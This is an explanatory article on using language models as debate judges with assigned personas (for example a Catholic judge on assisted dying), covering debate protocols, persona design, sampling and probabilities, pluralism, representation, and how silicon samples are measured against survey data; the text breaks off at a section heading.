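# Language models as debate judges with assigned moral or political viewpoints

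## How a language model is made to judge from a given viewpoint

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. People increasingly use language models as judges that read an argument between two sides and pick the winner. A persona judge is a language model whose instructions include a persona, which is a description of whose viewpoint to take. For example, a researcher could give the same debate about assisted dying to one judge described as a devout Catholic nurse and another described as a secular libertarian, then compare the verdicts. A default judge is the same kind of model with no persona. The appeal of persona judges is clearest on contested questions, where relying on one default judge would mean treating a single standpoint as the answer.

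### Debate and consultancy

Debate here means a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In that version, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that helps one debater hurts the other.

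Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know about passports beforehand, because each side had a reason to raise what the other left out. This approach depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treated as an empirical matter that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

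Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and both could choose the same one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) later assigned the answers in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write each round at the same time, so that neither could answer the other's latest argument and get the last word. They also showed each debate in both orders, in case judges favour the debater who appears first.

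Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. The judge can ask questions, but nobody argues back. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 and assigned the consultant the right answer half the time. If judges do better after debate than after consultancy, the opponent is the likely reason. Consultancy also resembles ordinary training from human feedback, where a person rates a system's answer without hearing the case against it.

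### Questions with no answer key

Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers, so each verdict was right or wrong, and a judge's accuracy was the percentage it got right. Debate was always meant to also cover questions whose answers can't be checked this way. The example questions in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) include what the solution to a system of equations is and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. Anyone can check a solution by substituting it back into the equations, but there is no comparable way to check an answer about the immigration policies.

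Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on questions of this second sort. One is whether a teacher who catches a student cheating should ignore it, knowing that the student badly needs to pass. Others are plain matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers accept that judge accuracy cannot be computed for such questions.

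More research might not supply an answer key for moral questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) imagine people without biases who have all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They expect that even then, individuals and cultures would disagree about which actions are good. They add that the correct action can depend on the community. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return, and returning at least half may be the correct move in one community but not in another. Accepting this doesn't require moral relativism, since they leave open whether some actions are objectively good and observe only that nobody can yet use objective good as a training target.

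Some verdicts on moral questions are better than others. Value questions usually include factual claims, such as what an immigration policy does to wages, and a debate can expose errors in those claims. Some moral questions are also barely contested. In one scenario from the 2025 collection, a judge is offered a large bribe to release a defendant whose guilt is clear, and few people of any persuasion would defend taking it. Where informed people do disagree, the available check is to compare the persona judge's decisions with those of the people it is supposed to resemble.

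### One judgment, step by step

Rahman and colleagues published their prompts (the instructions and material a model receives), so readers can follow a persona judgment from beginning to end. The prompts are about factual claims, but a prompt for a moral question has the same parts.

The prompt begins with a persona, which opens with "You are a" and gives the person's age, gender, political stance, household income, ethnicity, primary language, education and religion, and the type of place where they grew up. It then lists yes-or-no answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19, such as whether the virus was man-made, whether masks give real protection and whether hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment. Rahman and colleagues copied the demographic details and answers from people they had recruited online to judge the same kind of debate, so the persona judges had human counterparts.

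The model is then told to act as a judge, keep an analytical and objective tone, and treat evidence as verified only if the debater supplies both a highlighted point and a link to its source.

The model then receives the claim being debated, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, with a note of which debater is arguing that it is true and which that it is false.

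Between rounds, the judge reads the debate so far and writes a question to each debater by name. Each debater must address their question in their next turn. The debaters also write private planning notes, which the judge never sees.

Finally, the prompt asks the judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The judge should compare the evidence, assess the sources, and note any significant unsupported claims. It then answers "True" or "False" and gives its confidence from 1 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty.

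If the persona contains a "yes" to the question about masks, the model still has to extrapolate, because none of the thirteen answers compares cloth masks with surgical masks. It also has to decide how much weight to give the belief against the debaters' evidence, because the prompt contains both the belief and an instruction to be objective, without ranking them. A real believer already has some habit of weighing arguments against convictions, whereas the model's habit comes from training and the prompt doesn't control it.

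Carro and colleagues' 2025 judge prompt contains a question, two stances and a transcript, and asks which stance is the right one to take. They gave the judge no persona because they wanted it to be as open to persuasion as possible. Adding a persona above the prompt would create a persona judge for moral questions.

Many experiments also record a prior belief, which is the judge's position on the topic before the debate. Carro and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 both before and after the debate. Without the earlier answer, researchers can't tell whether the debate persuaded the judge or the judge would have given the same verdict anyway.

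In the debate prompts of Rahman and colleagues, the default judge differs from the persona judge in more than the persona. The default judge is called an "expert judge", has no rule about verified evidence and gives a verdict without a confidence figure, and the persona version differs on each of these points. Any of these differences could cause a gap between the two sets of verdicts, so a cleaner test would change only the persona.

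### Kinds of persona

The simplest way to assign a viewpoint is to give the model a demographic profile, such as "You are a 54-year-old woman from a rural area who left school at eighteen." The profile includes a social position but no opinions, so any view on euthanasia or taxation has to come from associations the model learned in training between people like that and particular views.

Researchers can also assign a viewpoint by stating a belief. In experiments published in 2026, Carro and colleagues gave some model judges a general belief about a topic, either true or false, before a debate on a narrower point. One false belief was that supersonic aircraft have never existed, and a related debate concerned American policy towards them in the 1970s. This method gives the model an opinion, but the model still has to guess how firmly the person holds it, why, and what evidence would change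 their mind.

Prompts often assign a political ideology in a single line, such as "You are a liberal". *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025), a software library for running groups of language models under different personas, contrasts that line with fuller descriptions. Such a label is efficient because it stands for many positions, but a dockworker and a software executive who are both liberals can disagree about a great deal. "Liberal" also means different things in different countries.

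A persona can name a country or culture, as in "You grew up in Indonesia and live there now." The model then has to fill in religion, region, class and generation, any of which may matter more to a moral question than nationality. If the debate is in English, the model may draw on what outsiders write about Indonesia rather than on what Indonesians write for one another.

A moral doctrine describes a rule rather than a particular person, as in "Judge as a utilitarian: prefer whichever option produces the most well-being overall." In principle, someone could work out the verdict from the rule and the facts and so catch the model in a mistake, which is hard to do with a profile. In practice, the doctrine leaves open whose well-being counts, over how many years, and what the likely consequences are. The rule also doesn't describe how people who call themselves utilitarians actually decide.

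The most specific way to describe a viewpoint is with an individual's record, which might be a voting history or a set of essays for a public figure and is usually a survey response for an ordinary person. Plurals can pick a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a national survey of Americans' backgrounds and political views, and turn that person's answers into a persona. Users can ask for a Californian under forty, for example, or draw respondents at random with weights that make the personas mirror the population. The model still has to extrapolate on anything the survey didn't cover, as it does with a bare profile, but it has more material to extrapolate from.

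Researchers can combine these kinds freely. Rahman and colleagues build each persona from a demographic profile and stated beliefs, both taken from an individual's record. Ashkinaze and colleagues separate the description of the person from the template, which contains instructions for enacting that description. A researcher can then vary the instructions while keeping the identity fixed. Some of the templates draw on theories of public deliberation that value personal experience and storytelling.

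### Where the practice comes from

Personas of this sort come largely from survey research. Argyle and colleagues, whose method Plurals borrows, built descriptions from survey respondents' records and had a language model answer as each person described. Researchers call a set of such answers a silicon sample when they use it in place of a sample of human respondents. The use of models as judges comes from machine learning, where human raters are slow and expensive. In 2018, Irving and colleagues expected that people would not have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and checking it by having a person and the model judge the same debate. Developers have since found it easier to give a general-purpose model written instructions for rating, and some now use models to assess the quality of arguments. A persona judge combines the two practices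 by using a model in place of a human rater and a persona to specify which rater the model stands in for.

### Base models, tuned models and how to read an answer

How a researcher assigns a persona depends on the type of model. A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so the researcher writes the beginning of a document, perhaps a first-person account by a rural voter that breaks off just before an opinion, and the model continues it. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions, typically on example responses and human ratings of responses, so the researcher can assign the persona directly with a prompt such as "You are a liberal." The further training also gives the model tendencies, such as a preferred tone and a reluctance to take sides, that can affect its answers despite the persona. When Carro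 and colleagues measured their debaters' opinions in 2025, the prompt had to forbid neutral answers, and they still needed a category for refusals.

Researchers can also choose to record the probability the model assigns to each verdict. Before producing each word or word fragment, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next one. A researcher with access to those probabilities can read them at the point where the verdict is due. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.45 and "False" 0.15, with the rest spread over words that are not verdicts. If we count only the two verdicts, the probability of "True" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The judge in Irving and colleagues' own small experiment worked in a similar way. It was an image classifier that was given a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The debater whose claimed digit had the higher score won, and the other eight digits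 were ignored.

The alternative is to sample one answer from the model according to the probabilities. A single sample from this judge is either "True" or "False" and doesn't show the 75%. Repeated samples give a rough estimate of it. With twenty, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about ten percentage points. To establish a debater's opinion, Carro and colleagues (2025) ran each question five times and kept the most common answer. This gives a stable stance but discards the split between answers, so they also computed an entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible answers. It is zero when every run agrees and reaches log 3, about 1.10, when two stances and refusal are equally common.

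Sampling depends on a setting called temperature (T), which raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1, the odds in the example stay at 3 to 1. At 0.2, which Rahman and colleagues used for their debaters, the odds become 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, so the judge would look almost unanimous however often researchers sampled it. If the judge first writes three paragraphs in favour of "True", the probability at the verdict mostly reflects those paragraphs, and researchers have to sample the whole chain of reasoning repeatedly to see the spread. Some companies do not release their models' probabilities, which leaves sampling as the only option.

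When a persona judge states its confidence as "75", that number is generated text, and it may not match the probability the model assigns to the verdict or the share of repeated samples that agree with it. The probability is also ambiguous. If the model assigns 75% to "True" under the persona of a rural voter, this could mean that one such voter would be fairly sure or that three in four such voters would answer "True", and the model's output doesn't show which.

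## What it means for a judge to represent a viewpoint

An instruction to judge "as a Catholic" doesn't specify what a correct verdict would be. Suppose two AI systems debate whether it is morally wrong for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help, and the judge must choose between "wrong" and "not wrong". The judge might stand for any of five things:

- the most common verdict among Catholics
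- the spread of verdicts among Catholics, meaning the share who would choose each side
- the verdict of one particular Catholic
- the verdict that Catholic doctrine implies
- the verdict that Catholics would reach after hearing the arguments

A judge can get one of these right and another wrong, because many Catholics disagree with their church about assisted dying.

### Five targets in one debate

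*Samaritanus bonus* (2020) is a letter on the care of dying people from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office. It describes euthanasia as "an intrinsically evil act, in every situation or circumstance" (quoted by Catholic News Agency) and also treats assisted suicide as always wrong. In another passage, quoted by Catholic Herald, it denies that anyone can justify the act by balancing principles against a patient's pain. A judge that applied this doctrine would always decide that the act is wrong, however movingly a debater described the patient's suffering.

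Facts about the case could still change the verdict, because the doctrine permits some acts that shorten life. Under the letter, a patient close to death may give up treatment that would only prolong life precariously or painfully. Doctors may also use deep sedation that hastens death, with the patient's informed consent where possible, but they may not withdraw food and water while the body still benefits from them. A persona judge that condemned every act that shortens life would misapply the doctrine, but a debate about the standard case would never reveal the mistake.

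Matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a model is following a doctrine. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar problem among language models making decisions for organisations. In one domain, the models' decisions were similarly accurate, but their decision processes differed widely in how well they followed the organisation's values.

Catholics' opinions on physician-assisted death are much more divided than Catholic doctrine. *About 6 in 10 Americans don’t have moral objections to medical aid* (Leppert, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,937 American adults from May 2025. Among Catholics, 40% called the practice morally wrong, 31% morally acceptable and 27% not a moral issue.

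The most common of the three answers is "morally wrong", which matches the doctrine. But the debate has only two verdicts, and 59% of Catholics gave one of the two answers that amount to "not wrong". If the opposing debater instead argued that assisted dying is "morally acceptable", and people who see no moral issue abstained, "wrong" would lead by 40% to 31%. The most common verdict therefore depends on how the organisers word the question. In another American survey, Lifeway Research (2025) found that 59% of Catholics considered assisted dying morally acceptable, almost twice Pew's 31%. Much of that gap may arise because Pew also let people answer that it is not a moral issue.

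To match the spread of opinion among Catholics, a judge would have to answer "not wrong" in about 60% of runs and "wrong" in about 40%. That judge would agree with a randomly picked Catholic only about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with about 60% for a judge that always answered "not wrong". A researcher who reported only agreement with individuals would therefore prefer the second judge, even though it shows no disagreement among Catholics.

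A persona described only as "a Catholic" can't be compared with any particular individual. More detail would help, such as how important religion is to the person. Among all American adults in the Pew survey, 59% of those who say religion is very important in their lives call assisted dying wrong, compared with 14% of those who say it is not too important. The persona should also include a country, since Pew surveyed only Americans.

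Even a list of someone's religious beliefs might not be enough to predict their verdict. In an older poll reported by Catholic News Agency, 72% of Catholics believed that some actions are intrinsically evil, but most didn't think that euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide was one of them. A model that used the general belief to predict that these people share the church's view of euthanasia and assisted suicide would be wrong about many of them.

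Opinion surveys like these can't show what Catholics would decide after hearing a debate. Some might learn the church's reasoning for the first time and move towards "wrong", while others might find the patient's case persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to recruit Catholics to judge the same debate as the model and ask them the same question, because someone can think one side argued better and still believe the other side is right. Even then, a different pair of debaters might produce different results. Of the five targets, the verdict after the arguments is closest to a debate judge's task.

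Designers don't always say what a persona is meant to represent. *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post about a simulated ethics committee called ADEPT, describes a debate over how to allocate scarce ventilators. One persona, a Catholic bioethicist, objected that taking a ventilator away from a patient came too close to intentional killing. That could be a claim about doctrine or about what Catholic bioethicists tend to think. The post suggests peer review as a way to decide whether a persona is representative. Theologians could review the persona's doctrine, but only a survey of Catholic bioethicists would show how many of them share its view.

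### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Researchers who want AI systems to reflect more than one set of values have drawn related distinctions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
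- A steerably pluralistic model can take on a perspective on request, and its answers are consistent with that perspective or follow from it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.

Matching the spread of Catholic verdicts is distributional pluralism with Catholics as the population, while applying Catholic doctrine is steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a moral dilemma may have only one faithful answer under a particular ethical framework, whereas members of a population may still disagree about it. The instruction to judge "as a Catholic" is ambiguous because it could refer to either a framework or a population. Giving the most common Catholic verdict fits neither category as well, since it steers the model towards a group but leaves out the group's disagreement.

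A single judge that picks one winner can't be Overton-pluralistic here, because both verdicts are reasonable under the definition. A panel that combines several judges' verdicts could be, if its organisers published the minority verdict and the reasons for it.

The three definitions don't specify whether the population has heard any arguments. Researchers could define the population as Catholics who have watched the debate, but they would then need evidence about those people. The definitions also don't cover an individual's verdict, although Sorensen and colleagues separately propose benchmarks that model individual raters.

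Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, also ask whose judgments define success, which might be those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of real people to measure it against. For a persona judge, specifying the group means replacing "a Catholic" with something like "Catholic adults in the United States in May 2025". A narrower description could be more informative, but surveys contain fewer people who fit it, so estimates of their views are less certain.

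### The argument in four premises

The case for using persona judges on contested value questions has four premises:

1. Different groups would judge the same value debate differently.
2. A default judge is closer to some groups than to others.
3. A persona makes the model judge as the group would.
4. The combined verdicts of persona judges stand for the population.

Opinion surveys give some support to the premise that groups differ. In the Pew survey, 60% of white evangelical Protestants called assisted dying wrong, compared with 5% of atheists. But the premise is about verdicts on a debate, and hearing the same arguments might move groups closer together or further apart. A direct test would be to give members of each group identical transcripts and compare their verdicts.

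Some groups also differ less than their labels suggest. Catholics were only five percentage points more likely than American adults in general to call assisted dying wrong (40% against 35%). A judge that always followed Catholic doctrine would widen that gap to 65 points, which would be correct if it represented the doctrine but would greatly exaggerate the difference if it represented Catholics.

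Sorensen and colleagues cite studies in which models' perspectives often skew male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. Most of that evidence concerns opinions, so researchers would also need to run the default judge on debates that people have judged and measure how far its verdicts are from each group's. They would have to repeat this for new models, since different training can produce different leanings. Even if the default judge does favour some groups, personas may not fix the problem.

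Whether a persona fixes this depends on its fidelity, which is how closely its answers match those of the people it describes. A persona can change the verdict without matching those people. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a group label but produce larger differences than real respondents show. A good test would compare the persona judge, the default judge and real members of the group on the same debates. The persona judge should be closer to the members than the default judge is, on the target the researchers chose beforehand.

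Such tests require the human judgments that persona judges are meant to replace. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2025) calls validation the obvious problem with replacing human participants. If researchers had to recruit Catholics for every new debate, they could use those people's verdicts instead. The practical case for persona judges therefore depends on generalising from topics that people have judged to topics they haven't. Researchers can test this by building personas with data on some topics and comparing the personas' verdicts with human verdicts on others.

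The premise about combined verdicts can fail even when each persona judge correctly returns its group's most common verdict. Suppose a panel has one Republican and one Democratic judge. In the Pew survey, 51% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, gave answers about assisted dying that amount to "not wrong". The panel would unanimously return "not wrong", although 35% of adults call assisted dying wrong. Judges that reproduced the spread of views within each party would avoid this error, but the organisers would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

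A panel can also match the population even when its individual judges are badly wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example of two equal groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these figures gets both groups wrong by 60 percentage points but still predicts correctly that half the population prefers A. The errors would stop cancelling out if the organisers changed the mix of groups or if one group's verdict mattered more for the decision. Evidence for the fourth premise should therefore include the match within each group as well as overall.

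### One framework that everyone accepts

A rival proposal uses one judge that applies a standard all sides accept, instead of representing group viewpoints. *LLM-judged policy debates*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes one version. Two debaters and a language model each state a position on a policy claim. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources, and the model responds with its own analysis and an updated position. After three such rounds, the model gives its final verdict. The organisers might also first train the model in a framework that all participants agree to use, such as economic efficiency, so that nobody has to argue about it again.

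The post mainly concerns policies where expert knowledge conflicts with conventional wisdom. The model usually starts with the conventional view, and the debaters' job is to point out findings that conflict with it. This has advantages over persona judges because nobody has to guess what Catholics or Republicans think, and readers can check the verdict against the rule, as they can with a moral doctrine. Manipulation is still a risk. One reader objected in a comment that debaters might just search for magic phrases that sway the model. Persona judges may have the same weakness.

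People often disagree about which framework a judge should use. In a debate on assisted dying, a judge applying economic efficiency would weigh costs against benefits, while Catholic doctrine rules out that kind of weighing. Choosing either framework would largely decide the debate in advance.

A shared framework could still settle some factual questions in the debate. *Samaritanus bonus* claims, for example, that good palliative care considerably reduces the number of people who request euthanasia. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying could agree on what evidence would confirm or refute that claim, and a single judge could assess the claim. Persona judges would then be needed only for the remaining disagreement.

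In the proposal, the participants also consent to the judge's standard, although people affected by a policy may have no part in that agreement. Persona judges usually lack even this much consent from the groups they are supposed to represent.

### Resemblance and authority

Even if all four premises were true and a panel of persona judges predicted the population's verdicts perfectly, people could still ask who gave the panel the right to decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises several meanings of representation distinguished by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Descriptive representation means resembling the people represented. Formalistic representation, which a legislator can have without resembling voters, concerns how the representative obtained the position (authorisation) and whether the people represented can punish a representative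 who fails them (accountability). A persona judge can resemble a group that never authorised it and can't remove it.

Better predictions wouldn't close this gap. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* describes a related problem with unelected representatives who create their own constituency. No election authorises them or holds them to account. Someone who writes a Catholic persona has similar freedom, because they decide which Catholics count and which of those Catholics' opinions matter.

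Authorisation is easier to imagine for a judge that represents a doctrine than for one that represents a range of opinions. Pope Francis approved *Samaritanus bonus* before its publication, according to Vatican News' *Euthanasia is a crime against human life* (2020). The same church authorities could examine a judge meant to represent Catholic doctrine and endorse or reject it. American Catholics have no equivalent body that could approve a judge as a fair reflection of their varied opinions.

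Jurors are also unelected, but the law sets out how courts select them, and each juror is a member of the public casting their own vote. No such law governs how a persona judge is selected, and its vote is not cast by a member of the public.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, develop this objection for research and technology development. They reviewed sixteen proposals, including three commercial products, for replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen cited greater speed or scale, eight cited lower costs, eight cited more diverse data and six cited protecting people from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome some practical problems, such as invented facts and outdated attitudes, but they argue that better models can't restore the power that participants lose.

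A human participant can withhold data, opt out, complain or resist. In a debate on assisted dying, a Catholic judge might refuse to choose either verdict, or complain that the organisers had left out disabled people. Someone could prompt a persona judge to make the same complaint, but the organisers would control the prompt and could delete it. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the simulated people belong to groups that researchers have excluded or exploited, because a simulation meant to remedy their exclusion would leave them out again.

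Using real people's records still raises the problem of consent. Someone who answers a national survey has agreed to let researchers study the answers, which isn't obviously the same as agreeing to let a model deliver new verdicts based on them. The 19 qualitative researchers interviewed for *‘Simulacrum of Stories’* (2024) were initially surprised by how closely a model's answers resembled the accounts they had heard from people. After several more exchanges, they identified fundamental limitations, including the loss of participants' consent and agency.

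Agnew and colleagues don't rule out substitution altogether. They would have participants help set a project's agenda and then monitor whether the substitutes reflect their views, with ways to give feedback and seek redress. Some people may prefer not to take part, but Agnew and colleagues think developers should ask them rather than assume this. In the assisted-dying debate, this approach would mean letting Catholics help choose the question and the persona, and giving them the power to have the judge corrected or withdrawn.

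### When persona judges might still be acceptable

The objections are much weaker if people, rather than persona judges, give the final verdict. Ashkinaze and colleagues present their simulated groups as inspired by human deliberation, not as a substitute for it. Before recruiting people, organisers could use persona judges in a pilot to find out whether a question is badly worded or a debate omits an argument important to some group. They could also use them as a check on a human panel. If a panel had no Catholic members and a Catholic persona reached a different verdict, the organisers might recruit some Catholics and ask for their verdicts.

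A pilot can still influence the outcome indirectly, however. If organisers send a debate to a human panel only when the persona judges disagree, the panel will never see the debates on which the personas mistakenly agree. Also sending the panel a random sample of the debates on which the personas agree would help reveal these mistakes.

Cases are harder when nobody can convene a suitable panel. Decisions may be urgent, there may be too many debates for people to judge, or the group may be hard to recruit. Taking part might also harm people, as when a debate about assisted dying distresses those who are terminally ill. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that the practical limitations of models don't defeat the argument for protecting participants from harm. But when a group is hard to recruit, researchers will probably also have little data for checking whether a persona represents its members.

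If no panel is possible, the realistic alternative to a persona judge may be a default judge. Nobody authorised the default judge either, so lack of authority is no reason to prefer it, and the choice depends mostly on which judge is more accurate. A persona judge carries an additional risk, because readers may think its verdict comes from the group. Organisers could reduce that risk by describing the result precisely. For example, they could write "A model estimates that 59% of American Catholics would say 'not wrong' before hearing the debate" instead of "the Catholic judge voted 'not wrong'". The first is a much weaker claim, and readers can check its figure against a survey.

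## How closely silicon samples match the people they imitate

Studies that compare silicon samples with real survey answers provide much of the evidence on whether a persona makes a model answer as a group would. Neither the people nor the models in these studies heard two sides argue before they answered, so the studies don't test verdicts on arguments. They are still relevant to persona judges, because a model that misjudges a group's views before a debate has the wrong starting point for predicting what the group would decide afterwards.

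### Four levels of match

Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 personas copied from them rate euthanasia from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Their answers could match at four levels:

- Group averages match if the people and the personas have the same mean rating.
- Answer distributions match if the same share of people and personas choose each rating.
- Individual answers match if each persona gives the same rating as the person it copies.
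- Relations between answers match if opinions that go together in people also go together in personas. For example, people who accept euthanasia may also tend to accept abortion.

Personas can match people's mean rating without matching the distribution of ratings, and can match the distribution without matching each person's answer. A mean rating of 4 could come from everyone answering 4, or from two-thirds answering 1 and one-third answering 10. Personas could reproduce that second distribution exactly and still give the 10s to the wrong people.

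A model can fail at the fourth level even when its answers to every question have the right distribution. For example, half of a group might accept both euthanasia and abortion while the other half rejects both. If every persona accepts exactly one of the two, with half choosing each, both questions show the correct 50% support, but no persona holds the same pair of views as anyone in the group. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, sort earlier evaluations into individual, distributional and correlational measures, and designed their own study to detect this kind of failure.

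When only two verdicts are possible, the first two levels are the same, because if 60% of a group votes for one side, 40% must vote for the other.

### Distance on an ordered scale

Many survey questions have ordered answers, so a measure of how well two distributions of answers match should penalize large misses more than small ones. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question that has four answers running from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Suppose every person answers "A great deal", one model always answers "A fair amount" and another always answers "Not at all". A measure that ignores the order would give both models the same score.

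The earth mover's distance (also called the 1-Wasserstein distance) takes the order into account. Think of each distribution as piles of earth, with one pile per answer. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the share moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For N answers numbered in order, this equals

Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over k = 1 to N − 1,

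where F(k) is the share of people who chose answer k or a lower one, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The model that always answers "A fair amount" is 1 step away from the people, and the one that always answers "Not at all" is 3 steps away. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by N − 1, the largest it can be, and subtract the result from 1. The two models then score 0.67 and 0, where 1 would be a perfect match.

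Real distributions usually overlap. If people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across the four answers and a model splits 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, the cumulative shares differ by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance is their sum, 0.7, and the score is about 0.77. With two answers, the distance is the difference between the share of people and the share of model responses that give the first answer.

### How a correct total can hide wrong groups

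As in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two groups with swapped preferences, errors within groups can cancel out in the total. Variance, which measures how spread out answers are, helps to show where the error is. The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|G)] + Var(E[Y|G])

Here Y is a person's answer and G is their group. The first part is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance of the groups' averages.

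Suppose two equally large groups vote on a motion. Among real people, 60% of one group and 40% of the other support it. Among the personas, 95% and 5% do.

| | Support in each group | Overall support | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% and 40% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Personas | 95% and 5% | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

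For a yes-or-no answer, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. This gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for each group of people and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for each group of personas. The group averages are 0.1 away from the overall average for people and 0.45 away for personas, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01 for people and 0.45² = 0.2025 for personas.

Overall support and total variance are the same in both populations, but two people from opposite groups would agree 48% of the time, compared with only 9.5% for two personas from opposite groups. The personas vary less within groups (flattening) and more between them (caricature). Total variance can't reveal either problem, because for a yes-or-no question it depends only on overall support.

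### Early results with GPT-3 and Pew questions

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. This standard therefore mainly concerns the fourth level of match.

"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its human data came from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies and from a separate survey about how Americans describe the two main parties. For each participant, GPT-3 produced one simulated respondent from a short first-person text.

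Using real participants' backgrounds corrects a model's bias about how common each background is. The overall voting pattern P(V) is the sum of P(V|B) × P(B) over all backgrounds B, where P(V|B) is the probability that someone with background B votes a certain way. GPT-3 was trained on the writing of internet users, who are not a representative mix of voters, so its own P(B) is wrong. A representative survey supplies a better P(B), but P(V|B) still comes from the model and has to be accurate. Similarly, choosing a representative mix of personas for a panel of judges can't fix personas that judge wrongly.

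Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from people's, and they should be able to infer the respondent's background from an answer. The answers should also follow naturally from the prompt and show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

In the first study, GPT-3 listed words describing Democrats and Republicans, as the human participants had done. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to evaluate the lists, who thought that a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-3's lists were therefore plausible, but a plausible list can still be wrong for the person it imitates. In two further studies, Argyle and colleagues found similar relationships between demographics, attitudes and reported behaviour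 in the human and simulated data.

Argyle and colleagues (2023) concluded that researchers studying American politics could use GPT-3 to explore hypotheses before paying for human participants. They also said that a model with algorithmic fidelity, meaning that it reproduces the patterns of opinion within human groups, cannot necessarily simulate a specific individual. American elections are probably a favourable test, because party loyalty predicts many other opinions and people often write about it.

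Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls with those of the American public and 60 demographic groups. They used the probability that a model assigned to each answer instead of sampling answers. Without a persona, every model's answers were further from the general public's than those of any of the 60 groups. For most models, the gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

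This supports the premise that a default judge is closer to some groups than to others, at least for opinions and for models of that period. The base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. But the leanings varied by topic, and two of the generally liberal models matched conservatives best on religion, so a model's overall political leaning is a poor guide to how it would judge a particular moral debate.

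Santurkar and colleagues then had models answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. The prompt indicated the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. The researchers counted only the format that worked best for each question, which makes the results look better than a researcher could expect from choosing one format in advance. Even so, most models improved only modestly, and the models still matched some groups better than others.

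One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, including near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, even though it reproduced little of the disagreement among them.

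### Three larger tests from 2026

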